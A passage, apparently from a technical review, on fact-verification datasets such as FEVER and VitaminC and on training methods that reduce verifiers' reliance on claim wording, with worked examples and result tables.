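A second experiment held the amount of data fixed. The researchers built training sets of 100,000 supported and refuted pairs, mixing FEVER and VitaminC in different proportions, and trained on each mixture three times. The higher the share of VitaminC, the better the models did on the symmetric and adversarial sets, so the amount of data can't fully explain the improvement.

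This experiment still changes several things at once. VitaminC's claims come from different annotators with different instructions, and many require comparing numbers. Its synthetic pairs also come from the same procedure as the symmetric test set. They make up 38% of VitaminC's supported and refuted training pairs, so if the researchers sampled at random, a training set drawn entirely from VitaminC would contain about 38,000 examples much like those in the test. This similarity could account for part of the improvement on the symmetric set. It is less likely to explain the results on the adversarial claims, which participants in the FEVER 2.0 competition wrote by other methods.

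Contrast could also help in two ways. A model might learn from seeing the same claim with two nearly identical sentences and opposite verdicts, since it can get both right only by using the difference between the sentences. Or it might learn from the dataset as a whole, because a claim's wording is a poor guide to the verdict when each claim appears with more than one verdict. The second effect doesn't require both contrasting examples to be in the sample. If the researchers drew the 100,000 claim-sentence pairs individually from the roughly 318,000 available, the sample would include a given pair's counterpart only about 30% of the time.

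A cleaner test would train models on two equal-sized sets from VitaminC, one with complete pairs and one with a randomly chosen half of each pair. If the models did equally well, near-identical evidence would matter less than the lack of predictive wording. Aarnes and Setty almost created the second kind of set by accident when their software removed repeated claims, which discarded one half of nearly every pair and cut a sample of 16,000 VitaminC examples to 7,987. Before training, they changed the rule to keep both halves, so their results don't provide the comparison.

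### The GPT-3 trial

The 2021 VitaminC paper also tested whether very large language models become sensitive to evidence on their own, using GPT-3. Given a few worked examples and asked to judge several claims, GPT-3 was much less sensitive to changes in the evidence than models trained on VitaminC.

"Get Your Vitamin C!" also tests GPT-3 on the reverse task, writing a claim that expresses what an edit changed. One edit changed the description of the boxer Diego Corrales's father from Puerto Rican to African American and of his mother from Dominican to Mexican. At its most predictable setting, GPT-3 wrote that he had a Puerto Rican father and a Mexican mother, which combines the old version with the new. At a more random setting, it gave the old version for both parents. BART, a much smaller model trained on VitaminC, got both right. On another edit, which raised the number of coronavirus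 cases in Germany from 349 to 444, GPT-3 at the more random setting added 20 deaths that the source did not mention.

These few examples come from one early model, so they are useful mainly as a record of what researchers saw in 2021. Later models do far better on VitaminC without any training on it.

### VitaminC in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use VitaminC both to train verifiers and to test larger systems. Liu and colleagues list it among the datasets for research on attacks against fact-checkers. *R2VC* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence, checks it and estimates its own confidence. The system is trained on VitaminC and evaluated on FEVER. The ALBERT results suggest that this change of dataset can reduce accuracy, though a newer model may be less affected.

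Jenkins and Cardei use VitaminC to test evidence selection for language models that search for documents before answering. Their method returns one set of passages that seem to support a claim and another that seem to refute it. The method sets its cut-offs on labelled examples so that each set should contain at least one correct passage at a chosen rate. FEVER is less suitable because its claims usually have evidence on only one side. In one VitaminC example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on a certain date, and two versions of the same paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627. With a target of 95% for each side, both sets contained a correct passage for 92.1% of the 1,196 two-sided claims, above the guaranteed minimum of 90%. This measures whether the sets contain the right evidence, and the method can still give the wrong verdict.

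Aarnes and Setty recently tested how well Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, judges the evidence itself, using VitaminC's real test edits. They kept only supported and refuted claims that involve a quantity, and only edits that change a number. This left 11,887 claim-evidence pairs, including 5,227 contrastive pairs.

One study compared an untuned model with three fine-tuned versions. The first was trained on claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims, and on copies of those claims with altered numbers and unchanged evidence. The second was trained on VitaminC, and the third on both datasets.

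| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Pair accuracy | Supporting sentence wrongly judged | Refuting sentence wrongly judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| QuanTemp, with altered claims | 78.35% | 54.45% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The last two columns are shares of the contrastive pairs.

The untuned model probably judges evidence better than its score suggests. It failed to give a verdict in the required format for 704 of the 11,887 items, and Aarnes and Setty counted these as errors. It was right on 96.68% of the remaining items. If the format failures were spread evenly, about 11% of contrastive pairs would contain at least one, which could account for most of the 15.75% of pairs it failed. The untuned model also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each answer, while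 the fine-tuned versions gave only a verdict.

Training on altered claims made the model worse at this test than no training, even though that data also contains near-identical pairs with opposite verdicts. For example, the model took "$24.9 million" in the evidence as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers are close, which works when someone has replaced the claim's number but fails when the claim sets a limit. Adding a warning about this mistake to the prompt raised pair accuracy to 69.16%, still well below that of the untuned model. So a model can learn a new shortcut from contrastive training data if the changes are all of one kind.

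Conversely, the version trained only on VitaminC scored 80.86% on QuanTemp, compared with 97.52% for the version trained on QuanTemp. Training on both gave the best results on both datasets, including 98.20% on QuanTemp, so the model could learn both skills together.

These scores aren't directly comparable with ALBERT's 88.87% on the real part, which included non-numerical edits and the verdict "not enough information". Qwen3's pretraining data might also have included test pairs, since anyone can download the dataset from Hugging Face. Having seen the labelled pairs could help the model, but knowing the facts from Wikipedia would help little, because each claim in a contrastive pair appears with evidence that supports it and evidence that refutes it. An 8-billion-parameter model scores 98% on the numerical part of VitaminC, which leaves little room to measure further progress. The harder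 cases are probably the ones Aarnes and Setty left out, where a sentence is about the right fact but doesn't quite settle the claim.

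## Training methods that discount claim wording

VitaminC counters give-away phrases with new training data. It takes less work to keep FEVER's training claims and change how much the verifier learns from each one, or to correct its output afterwards. Most of these methods need a measure of how strongly a claim's wording predicts its verdict. This measure can come from phrase counts or from a *bias model*, a deliberately limited model that learns to predict verdicts from such wording.

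### Re-weighting the training claims

The paper that introduced the symmetric test, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, also proposed a training method. It gives each training example *i* an extra weight *αᵢ*, which can't be negative, so that the example counts 1 + *αᵢ* times. The bias of a phrase *w* towards a verdict *c* is then the weighted share of the claims containing *w* that have that verdict:

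*b*(*w*, *c*) = [sum of (1 + *αᵢ*) over claims with *w* and verdict *c*] / [sum of (1 + *αᵢ*) over all claims with *w*]

The researchers look for weights that leave no phrase leaning heavily towards any verdict. They minimise

Σ over phrases *w* of max over verdicts *c* of *b*(*w*, *c*) + λ‖*α*‖

The maximum picks out the verdict that each phrase favours most. ‖*α*‖ is the length of the vector of extra weights, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large ones. The verifier then trains on the weighted loss, where *L* is the ordinary loss on one example:

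Σ over examples *i* of (1 + *αᵢ*) · *L*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Suppose a phrase occurs in nine refuted claims and one supported claim. Without extra weights, its bias towards *refutes* is 9/10. Extra weight on a refuted claim would raise the bias, so only the supported claim gets extra weight, *α*, and the bias becomes 9 / (10 + *α*). An extra weight of 8 would lower it to one half, but the penalty keeps the weight below 8 if λ is large enough. With λ = 0.04 and no other phrases to consider, 9 / (10 + *α*) + 0.04*α* is smallest at *α* = 5. The supported claim then counts six times, and the bias is 9/15, or 60%.

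Real claims contain many phrases, and weighting one claim shifts the balance of every phrase in it, so the researchers solve for all the weights together. They do this once, before training, and any verifier can use the weights.

On FEVER, the weights reduced the link between wording and verdict, as intended. The share of "did not" claims labeled *refutes* fell from 83% to 35%, and the share for "yet to" fell from 90% to 33%, both close to an even split among three verdicts. To produce these drops, "did not" claims with other verdicts must count about nine times as much, on average, as the refuted ones, and "yet to" claims with other verdicts about 18 times as much. A small number of unusual claims therefore has a large influence on training, and any wrong labels among them do more harm.

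In the original experiments, accuracy on the generated symmetric pairs rose from 55.9% to 59.3% for ESIM and from 58.3% to 61.6% for BERT. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell from 80.8% to 76.0% for ESIM and from 86.2% to 84.6% for BERT. Some loss is expected because the same phrases predict the verdict in FEVER's development set, so a verifier that relies on them less loses some correct answers there. In later experiments, though, BERT lost almost no accuracy on ordinary FEVER. Schuster and colleagues averaged five runs and found a gain of 4.2 points on the generated pairs with no loss on ordinary FEVER. Utama and colleagues also ran the method five times and found a gain of 3.8 points and a loss of 0.3. Neither group repeated the experiment with ESIM, which had the larger loss.

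### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

Phrase counts capture only cues that are short runs of words. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaced them with a claim-only model, which can learn any feature of the claim that predicts the verdict. They trained it alongside the verifier and discarded it afterwards.

In their *product of experts* method, the two models' probabilities are multiplied during training. If the claim-only model gives verdict *c* the probability *b*(*c*) and the verifier gives it *m*(*c*), the combined probability is

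*p*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) · *m*(*c*) / Σ over verdicts *k* of *b*(*k*) · *m*(*k*)

The loss is −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the combined probability of the correct verdict *y*. When the claim-only model already assigns *y* a high probability, *p*(*y*) is high almost regardless of the verifier's output, so the verifier learns little from that example.

*Debiased focal loss* scales the verifier's own loss directly:

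*L* = −(1 − *b*(*y*))^γ · log *m*(*y*)

A larger γ discounts easy examples more steeply. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set it to 2 throughout.

For example, the claim-only model might give a claim containing "did not" a 90% probability of *refutes* and 5% for each of the other two verdicts. The verifier, which has just started training, gives each verdict a probability of one third. The table shows the training signal, which is how strongly the loss pushes up the verifier's score for the correct verdict (the size of the gradient).

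| Case | Claim-only probability of the correct verdict | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is refuted, as its wording suggests | 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| The claim is supported, despite its wording | 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.950 | 0.602 |
| Another claim, with no cue in its wording | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.296 |

Product of experts cuts the training signal from the refuted claim to 15% of its ordinary size and strengthens the signal from the supported claim. Debiased focal loss cuts the refuted claim's signal to 1%. It also weakens the signal from the claim with no cue, because even a uniform guess gives the correct verdict a third of the probability.

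Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that product of experts raised BERT's score on the symmetric test from 56.5% to 66.3% and its accuracy on the ordinary test from 86.0% to 86.5%. Debiased focal loss reached 64.0% on the symmetric test, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell to 83.1%, perhaps because the verifier learned almost nothing from claims whose wording strongly hinted at the label.

Other researchers got worse results with product of experts. Utama and colleagues found that symmetric accuracy rose by 3.8 points and ordinary accuracy fell by 2.5. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a symmetric gain of 5.5 points and an ordinary loss of 3.1. Both groups trained the claim-only model first and then froze it, which may explain part of the difference from the original result. The original result was also reported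 without a range over repeated runs, so some of its symmetric gain of almost 10 points could be due to chance. *Learning from others' mistakes* miscopies the original ordinary accuracy as 84.46% instead of 86.46%, which turns a small gain into a loss.

Utama and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on ordinary test data to the weak training signal from claims that the bias model can solve, which in effect shrinks the training set. They checked this on natural language inference, where most of the lost accuracy was on such examples. Adding the bias model back at prediction time restored the ordinary accuracy but also brought back the poor results on HANS, a test that McCoy and colleagues designed to make the word-overlap rule fail.

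A variant called *learned-mixin* raises the bias model's probabilities to a power that the verifier learns for each example, which can remove the bias model's influence on training where it is unhelpful. Utama and colleagues found that it gained 2.5 points on version 0.1 and lost 2.7 on ordinary FEVER.

### Lowering confidence instead of weight

Utama and colleagues designed *confidence regularisation* to keep the training signal from easy claims. They first train an ordinary verifier, called the teacher. They then soften its probabilities wherever the claim-only model does well, and train a second verifier of the same design to reproduce the softened probabilities. If the teacher gives verdict *c* the probability *t*(*c*), and the claim-only model gives the correct verdict the probability β, the target is

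*s*(*c*) = *t*(*c*)^(1−β) / Σ over verdicts *k* of *t*(*k*)^(1−β)

When β = 0, the teacher's probabilities are unchanged, and when β = 1, all verdicts become equally likely. Suppose the teacher gives *refutes* 90% and the other two verdicts 5% each. If *refutes* is correct and the claim-only model also gives it 90% (β = 0.9), the targets become 40%, 30% and 30%. If the claim-only model gives the correct verdict only 5% (β = 0.05), the target for *refutes* falls only to 89%. The softening never reverses the order of the verdicts, so the second verifier still learns which one the teacher rated most likely. The formula has no setting to tune.

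This method had the highest ordinary accuracy of those Utama and colleagues compared, at 86.4% against 85.8% for plain BERT. It gained 2.6 points on version 0.1 of the symmetric test and 1.8 points on version 0.2. The gain on version 0.1 was smaller than those from re-weighting or product of experts.

Some of the benefit may be unrelated to shortcuts. On natural language inference, the researchers trained a second model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, without a bias model. This raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%, compared with 69.1% for the full method. About two fifths of the full method's gain was therefore achieved without any information about the bias.

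The method also requires enough training examples without the shortcut. In a dataset of paired questions from Quora, a word-overlap model was correct with more than 80% confidence on 53% of examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most softened targets were therefore close to uniform, and accuracy on ordinary duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

### Bias models for unidentified shortcuts

Using a claim-only model to capture the shortcut requires already suspecting that a claim's wording reveals the verdict. In a second 2020 paper, the group that introduced confidence regularisation removed this requirement by using a copy of the verifier trained briefly on a small random sample (2,000 examples for MNLI), reasoning that models learn surface cues first. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) quotes that paper's results on FEVER. With this kind of bias model and confidence regularisation,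 the verifier scored 87.9% on the development set and 66.1% on version 0.2 of the symmetric test. The symmetric score is about the same as with a claim-only model, so knowing the shortcut in advance may matter less than expected.

*Learning from others' mistakes* limits the bias model's size instead of its data. Its *weak learner* is TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the BERT verifier. TinyBERT is trained on the full dataset, with both the claim and the evidence as input. The researchers then freeze it and train the verifier with product of experts.

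To see what the weak learner had learned, the researchers examined 1,000 MNLI training examples on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment in another 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared many words. It had therefore learned two known shortcuts without anyone specifying them, though the researchers looked mainly for shortcuts that others had already described.

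Examples where the weak learner is confidently wrong keep influencing the verifier even after it has learned the correct verdict. Suppose the weak learner assigns 90% probability to a wrong verdict and 5% to the correct one, while the verifier assigns 90% to the correct verdict and 5% to the wrong one. Their normalized product assigns only 49% to the correct verdict, so training keeps pushing the verifier as if its own probability for that verdict were still low.

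Training a main model to discount a weak learner's predictions can hurt accuracy when the weak learner is too large. With a weak learner of 41 million parameters trained on MNLI, the main model correctly classified 97% of the HANS examples that break the word-overlap rule but only 3% of those that follow it. On MNLI itself it scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because it had largely learned to contradict the weak learner. A larger weak learner solves more examples by valid methods, and the main model then learns to avoid those methods too.

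On FEVER, the method with TinyBERT raised the symmetric score from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0%. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised ordinary accuracy to 85.3% but lowered the symmetric score to 57.9%.

### Calibrating the bias model

Product of experts uses the bias model's probabilities, so it matters whether they are accurate as well as whether the top verdict is right. A model is *calibrated* if the verdicts to which it gives 70% turn out correct about 70% of the time. Xiong and colleagues show why this matters. If training goes as well as possible, the verifier's probability for each verdict ends up proportional to

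*P*(verdict | claim and evidence) / *b*(verdict)

The first term is the true probability in the training data. Dividing by the bias model's output is meant to remove the part that the claim's wording explains.

Suppose two verdicts are equally common overall, but claims with a certain wording are refuted 70% of the time. For one such claim, the claim and evidence together make *refutes* 90% likely. Dividing by a calibrated bias model's probabilities gives ratios of 0.9/0.7 for *refutes* and 0.1/0.3 for *supports*, so the verifier gives *refutes* 79%. But if the bias model is overconfident and gives *refutes* 95%, the ratios become 0.9/0.95 and 0.1/0.05, and the verifier learns the wrong verdict, giving *refutes* only 32%. Xiong and colleagues prove that this reversal happens exactly when the bias model's probability for the most likely verdict is higher than the true probability given both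 texts.

MoCaD adds a correction step between training the bias model and training the verifier, using either temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration. *Temperature scaling* divides the bias model's raw scores by a single fitted number, which makes it more or less confident without changing its top verdict. *Dirichlet calibration* fits a full linear transformation of the log probabilities, which can also shift probability from one verdict to another. On FEVER, the claim-only model's calibration error was 7.11 before correction, 6.23 after temperature scaling and 1.73 after Dirichlet calibration.

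With product of experts, the score on version 0.1 of the symmetric test set was 62.0% without calibration, 63.3% with temperature scaling and 65.9% with Dirichlet calibration. Ordinary accuracy was 84.0%, 82.0% and 87.1% respectively, so the Dirichlet version fully recovered the accuracy of ordinary training. Three other ways of combining the models produced the same ranking of calibration methods on the symmetric tests.

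Part of this gain may have little to do with wording. *Refutes* makes up only about a fifth of FEVER's training claims, but the symmetric test and the development pairs used here have nearly equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. A well-calibrated bias model reproduces the training frequencies, so dividing by its output also removes the verifier's tilt away from *refutes*. Xiong and colleagues cite the different mix of verdicts to explain why some of their verifiers did better on the development set than ordinarily trained ones. A useful control would be a bias model that ignores the claim and always outputs the training frequencies. Any gain over that control would come from discounting the wording.

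The theory also assumes that, once the verdict is known, the cues in the claim are independent of all other information relevant to the verdict. This is doubtful when the bias model takes the whole claim as input, because the verifier also has to compare that claim with the evidence.

### Subtracting the claim-only output

*Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CLEVER, which corrects a verifier's predictions rather than changing how the verifier is trained. CLEVER trains an ordinary verifier and a claim-only model separately. At prediction time, it subtracts the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's and chooses the verdict with the highest result.

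In one example from the CLEVER paper, the claim is that the electric chair is an optional form of execution in four states, including Idaho. The evidence lists Virginia instead of Idaho, so the correct verdict is *refutes*. The verifier gives *supports* a probability of 89%, and the claim-only model gives it 98%. Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's leaves −0.09 for *supports* and +0.09 for *refutes*, so CLEVER predicts *refutes*.

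With two verdicts, CLEVER chooses the one that the evidence makes more likely than the claim alone does. This suits symmetric sets, where each claim appears with evidence pointing both ways, but is riskier on ordinary claims. If the claim-only model assigns *supports* 98% and the verifier, given good supporting evidence, assigns it 97%, CLEVER answers *refutes*. Xu and colleagues mention a coefficient that controls how much to subtract, which could reduce this risk, but it doesn't appear in their final formula. Their main comparison doesn't report accuracy on ordinary FEVER, where such errors would show up.

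On the symmetric test, CLEVER scored 84.7%, against 72.1% for BERT with ordinary training. These scores aren't comparable with those from other papers, because Xu and colleagues left the "not enough information" claims out of the training data. That change alone seems to have raised the BERT baseline by about 14 points, more than any of the debiasing methods gained, probably because a verifier trained on all three verdicts sometimes predicts "not enough information", which is always wrong on this test. CLEVER still did better than the methods Xu and colleagues retrained in the same way, including product of experts (76.4%) and its Dirichlet-calibrated version (78.6%).

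They also report a rise from 78.1% to 90.2% on a new test called Hard, which consists of development claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. This is much weaker evidence, because the claim-only model favours the wrong verdict on these claims by construction, so subtracting its output pushes towards the right one. If the same claim-only model was used to pick the claims and for the subtraction, a verifier that always gave both verdicts 50% would score 100% after the subtraction. On the claims from the FEVER 2.0 competition, which were not selected this way, CLEVER scored 68.3% and product of experts 67.2%, a difference within the range of repeated runs.

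### Masking influential words

*Divergence-based regularisation*, the method that Li and colleagues propose, works on individual words. They first train an ordinary model and use its gradients to find the three words or word pieces in each example that contribute most to the correct verdict. They then train a new verifier on the original text and on a copy with those words masked, and penalise differences between its two predictions:

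*L* = ordinary loss + λ · JSD(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the predictions for the original and masked texts, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. It measures how far each prediction is from their average, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Training a verifier to ignore the most influential words may teach it to ignore words it needs, such as "English" and "American" in the symmetric set about the actor Tim Roth. Li and colleagues therefore mask an example's words only with a certain probability, which is higher when a small model can predict the verdict confidently from those words alone. On version 0.1, this soft masking scored 59.2%, whereas masking the words in every example scored 55.1%, the same as their BERT baseline.

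The gain of 4.1 points over that baseline is uncertain because Li and colleagues probably took the baseline's scores from *Learning from others' mistakes*. The scores on FEVER, version 0.1 and three inference tests all match after rounding. The two verifiers would then have been trained in different laboratories, one for 3 passes through the data and the other for 12. Li and colleagues' table also lists a 2023 method based on contrastive learning that scores higher than theirs, with 63.3% on version 0.1 and 68.4% on version 0.2.

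More recent work has moved towards prompted language models and other kinds of evidence. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for checking statements against tables, has a language model write a statement's opposite and then generates a small database-style program to check each version. The two versions resemble a contrastive pair built at prediction time, but CRAFT compares them to draw more information from the table and doesn't estimate how much a claim's wording alone reveals about the verdict.

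### The scores side by side

Each cell in the table gives accuracy with ordinary training and then with the method. Ordinary accuracy is measured on FEVER's development set. All the BERT verifiers are, or appear to be, the base size.

| Method | Source | Base model | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric 0.1 | Symmetric 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* | ESIM | 80.8 → 76.0 | 55.9 → 59.3 | – |
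| Re-weighting | *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* | BERT | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 | – |
| Re-weighting | Utama and colleagues | BERT | 85.8 → 85.5 | 57.9 → 61.7 | 64.4 → 66.5 |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | 86.0 → 86.5 | 56.5 → 66.3 | – |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | BERT | 85.8 → 83.3 | 57.9 → 61.7 | 64.4 → 65.5 |
| Product of experts | Xiong and colleagues | BERT | 87.1 → 84.0 | 56.5 → 62.0 | 63.9 → 65.9 |
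| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | 86.0 → 83.1 | 56.5 → 64.0 | – |
| Learned-mixin | Utama and colleagues | BERT | 85.8 → 83.1 | 57.9 → 60.4 | 64.4 → 64.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | BERT | 85.8 → 86.4 | 57.9 → 60.5 | 64.4 → 66.2 |
| Weak learner | *Learning from others' mistakes* | BERT | 85.6 → 82.0 | 55.1 → 60.0 | – |
| Weak learner plus ordinary loss | *Learning from others' mistakes* | BERT | 85.6 → 85.3 | 55.1 → 57.9 | – |
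| MoCaD, Dirichlet, with product of experts | Xiong and colleagues | BERT | 87.1 → 87.1 | 56.5 → 65.9 | 63.9 → 69.1 |
| CLEVER | Xu and colleagues | BERT, two verdicts | – | 72.1 → 84.7 | – |
| Divergence-based regularisation | Li and colleagues | BERT | 85.6 → 86.4 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 63.1 → 66.4 |

The scores for CLEVER seem to come from version 0.1, since its 379 supported and 338 refuted test pairs exactly match the counts expected for the generated part of that version.

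Every method in the table improved on ordinary training, and several did so with little or no loss on ordinary FEVER. The gains are small compared with the effect of changing the base model. After ordinary training on FEVER, ALBERT-base scored 81% on version 0.2, 12 points above the best debiased BERT. All the BERT scores on version 0.2 are below 75%, the most an additive model can reach on complete sets of four, so none of them proves that the verifier compared the claim with the evidence.

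### Overcorrection on version 0.1

The gains on version 0.1 have another weakness, because that version includes the generated pairs but leaves out the original FEVER pair from each set, which favors a verifier that has learned to discount claim wording.

A claim-only model that gets a share *p* of the original pairs right scores (2 − *p*) / 3 on the generated pairs. A model that also ignores the evidence but always gives the opposite verdict to the first model therefore scores (1 + *p*) / 3. If *p* is 79%, the second model scores about 60%, slightly better than ordinary BERT. It would score 50% on complete sets.

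None of the verifiers in the table behaves like this in general, since most remain at least 82% accurate on ordinary FEVER. But a partial shift in that direction would raise a verifier's score on version 0.1 even if it used the evidence no better. The results of Utama and colleagues are consistent with some overcorrection. Product of experts gained 3.8 points on version 0.1. The same gain on the three new pairs in each complete set would raise the score on version 0.2 by 2.9 points if accuracy on the original pairs stayed the same. The actual gain was 1.1, so the verifier may have lost accuracy on those pairs. For confidence regularisation, the expected gain is 2.0 and the actual gain 1.8, which suggests little or no such loss. These estimates are rough, because version 0.2 also contains new cases and scores vary between runs.

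This effect alone can't explain CLEVER's score of 84.7%, because a purely contrarian model can reach at most 66.7% on the generated pairs.

### Variation between runs and tuning

*Learning from others' mistakes* reports 59.95% ± 3.3 for its main debiasing method and 55.13% ± 1.5 for ordinary BERT, averaged over six runs. The difference between the averages is more than three times its standard error, so the method seems to help on this test set. Comparing single runs is much less reliable because, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, one run of the method would score lower than one run of ordinary BERT about 9% of the time.

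The variation also makes the methods hard to rank. In the comparison by Utama and colleagues, re-weighting and product of experts both averaged 61.7% on version 0.1. On version 0.2, re-weighting scored 66.5% ± 1.3 and confidence regularisation 66.2% ± 0.6, a gap too small to separate them over five runs. Repeating the training also doesn't make up for the small number of symmetric sets, because every run is tested on the same ones.

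Scores for the same method also differ between papers by as much as scores for different methods do. *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on generating extra training data, lists confidence regularisation at 64.75% on version 0.2, while the original paper reports 66.2%. *IBADR* takes the lower figure from earlier work and compares it with a BERT baseline of 63.84%, so the method appears to gain 0.9 points instead of 1.8.

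Tuning on the test set could produce gains of similar size. Version 0.1, unlike version 0.2, has no development set, so anyone choosing settings by symmetric accuracy had to use the test pairs. Choosing the best of six runs by test score would add about 1.3 standard deviations on average, or about 4 points if the standard deviation is 3.3. That is nearly the whole gain from the weak learner. Some researchers took care to avoid this. Utama and colleagues kept the default setting for learned-mixin because they had no suitable data for tuning, and Xiong and colleagues chose their calibration setting by ordinary accuracy.

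Researchers can tune a method to the test even without looking at test scores. They use a claim-only bias model on FEVER because they know the symmetric test targets cues in the claim. Utama and colleagues say they chose the features for each bias model to match the test. Success then shows that a method can remove a shortcut that someone has already found and measured, but a new dataset may have others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues can combine several bias models by multiplying all their probabilities, but someone still has to specify each shortcut. Weak learners remove that need, but they may treat simple, sound reasoning as a shortcut. *Causal Walk* (2024) argues that re-weighting methods have trouble recognising biased examples when a verdict depends on several pieces of evidence, because the patterns are more complicated.

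### Information in the claim that a verifier needs

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that the features a claim-only model uses may include information that the full task requires. For example, a verifier that couldn't detect the word "not" would misjudge negated claims. They cite an earlier method that tried to remove such features from a model's internal representation of the sentence, and say that it lowered accuracy even on examples chosen to be free of the bias. Re-weighting and product of experts are safer in this respect because the verifier still receives the whole claim, and training only reduces the reward for relying on it alone.

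Subtraction is riskier because the claim-only output can contain useful information about the claim instead of a bias, and subtracting it then makes the answer worse. Xu and colleagues describe these errors on claims with no obvious cue, such as one that Scandinavia includes the remote Norwegian islands of Svalbard and Jan Mayen. They suggest treating claims differently according to how biased they are.

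The wording or topic of a real claim may also help predict whether it is true. Suppose 80% of the claims in some category are false, and the available evidence is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then (0.2/0.8) × 2, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. A verifier trained to discount the category would use only the evidence and give 67%.

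Which figure is better depends on how it will be used. FEVER's verdicts describe how the evidence bears on the claim, so a verifier should discount the category. A newsroom deciding which claims to investigate first wants to know which are probably false, so discounting the category would discard useful information. It could report the verifier's verdict and the claim-only estimate separately.

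## Training on pairs with opposite verdicts

Re-weighting and bias models change how a verifier learns from FEVER's claims. Researchers can also add training pairs that share most of their wording but have opposite verdicts, so that the claim alone no longer determines the verdict. VitaminC has several hundred thousand such pairs, but much smaller sets also have an effect. Software can generate the pairs.

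### Fine-tuning on a few hundred symmetric pairs

Thorne and Vlachos continued training verifiers they had already trained on FEVER, using the 708 development pairs of the symmetric dataset, which is less than 1% of the size of FEVER. BERT's accuracy on the 712 symmetric test pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, a kind of loss known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

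Thorne and Vlachos attribute the drop in accuracy to the change in the mix of verdicts. The symmetric pairs include no "not enough information" cases, so fine-tuning never rewards the model for giving that verdict, which is correct for about a third of FEVER's test claims. If the whole drop came from those claims, BERT would misjudge about 24 more of every 100 of them. Their experiments on natural language inference (NLI) support this explanation. An ESIM model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell almost to chance after fine-tuning on an antonym set in which every answer was "contradiction". It fell only from 77.9% to 75.4% after fine-tuning on a numerical reasoning set, where the mix of labels changed less.

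There is a second possible cause. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), which proposed this kind of experiment for analysing difficult test sets, attributes such losses to either a different mix of labels or cues found in only one dataset. Both apply here, since "did not" predicts the verdict in FEVER but not in the symmetric pairs. Adding some "not enough information" pairs to the fine-tuning data would help separate their effects.

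### Elastic weight consolidation

To limit forgetting, Thorne and Vlachos used *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for the original task. The loss during fine-tuning is

*L*(θ) = *L*_FT(θ) + Σ over weights *i* of (λ/2) · *Fᵢ* · (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

*L*_FT is the ordinary loss on the symmetric pairs, θᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after training on FEVER, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. *Fᵢ* comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to a small change in that weight. Computing the whole matrix is impractical, so Thorne and Vlachos estimate each *Fᵢ* by squaring gradients on a sample of examples.

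A plain L2 penalty sets every *Fᵢ* to 1, so it penalizes a change of a given size equally for every weight. Suppose λ is 2 and two weights each move by 0.1. L2 adds 0.01 to the loss for each. If their Fisher values are 4 and 0.01, EWC adds 0.04 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the model adapts mainly through the second.

Each cell below gives accuracy on FEVER, then on the symmetric test, averaged over five runs. GloVe and ELMo are two ways of representing words for ESIM. "Merged" means training from the start on FEVER and the symmetric pairs together.

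| Verifier | FEVER only | Merged | Fine-tuned | With L2 | With EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, GloVe | 79.9 / 68.4 | 79.6 / 69.4 | 70.8 / 74.2 | 73.3 / 73.3 | 74.6 / 73.2 |
| ESIM, ELMo | 80.2 / 64.0 | 80.3 / 66.5 | 76.5 / 68.7 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 78.1 / 69.2 |
| BERT | 86.9 / 74.8 | 86.9 / 79.2 | 78.8 / 87.1 | 79.9 / 86.7 | 82.2 / 85.1 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1 / 78.3 | 88.1 / 87.0 | 82.5 / 91.0 | 83.1 / 91.0 | 85.1 / 89.6 |

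EWC kept more FEVER accuracy than L2 for all four models but gained slightly less on the symmetric test. For BERT, it was 2.3 points better on FEVER and 1.6 points worse on the symmetric pairs. A stronger L2 penalty might have similarly raised FEVER accuracy and lowered symmetric accuracy. Thorne and Vlachos varied the settings to show that EWC loses less FEVER accuracy than unpenalised fine-tuning for the same symmetric gain, but they did not include L2 in that comparison.

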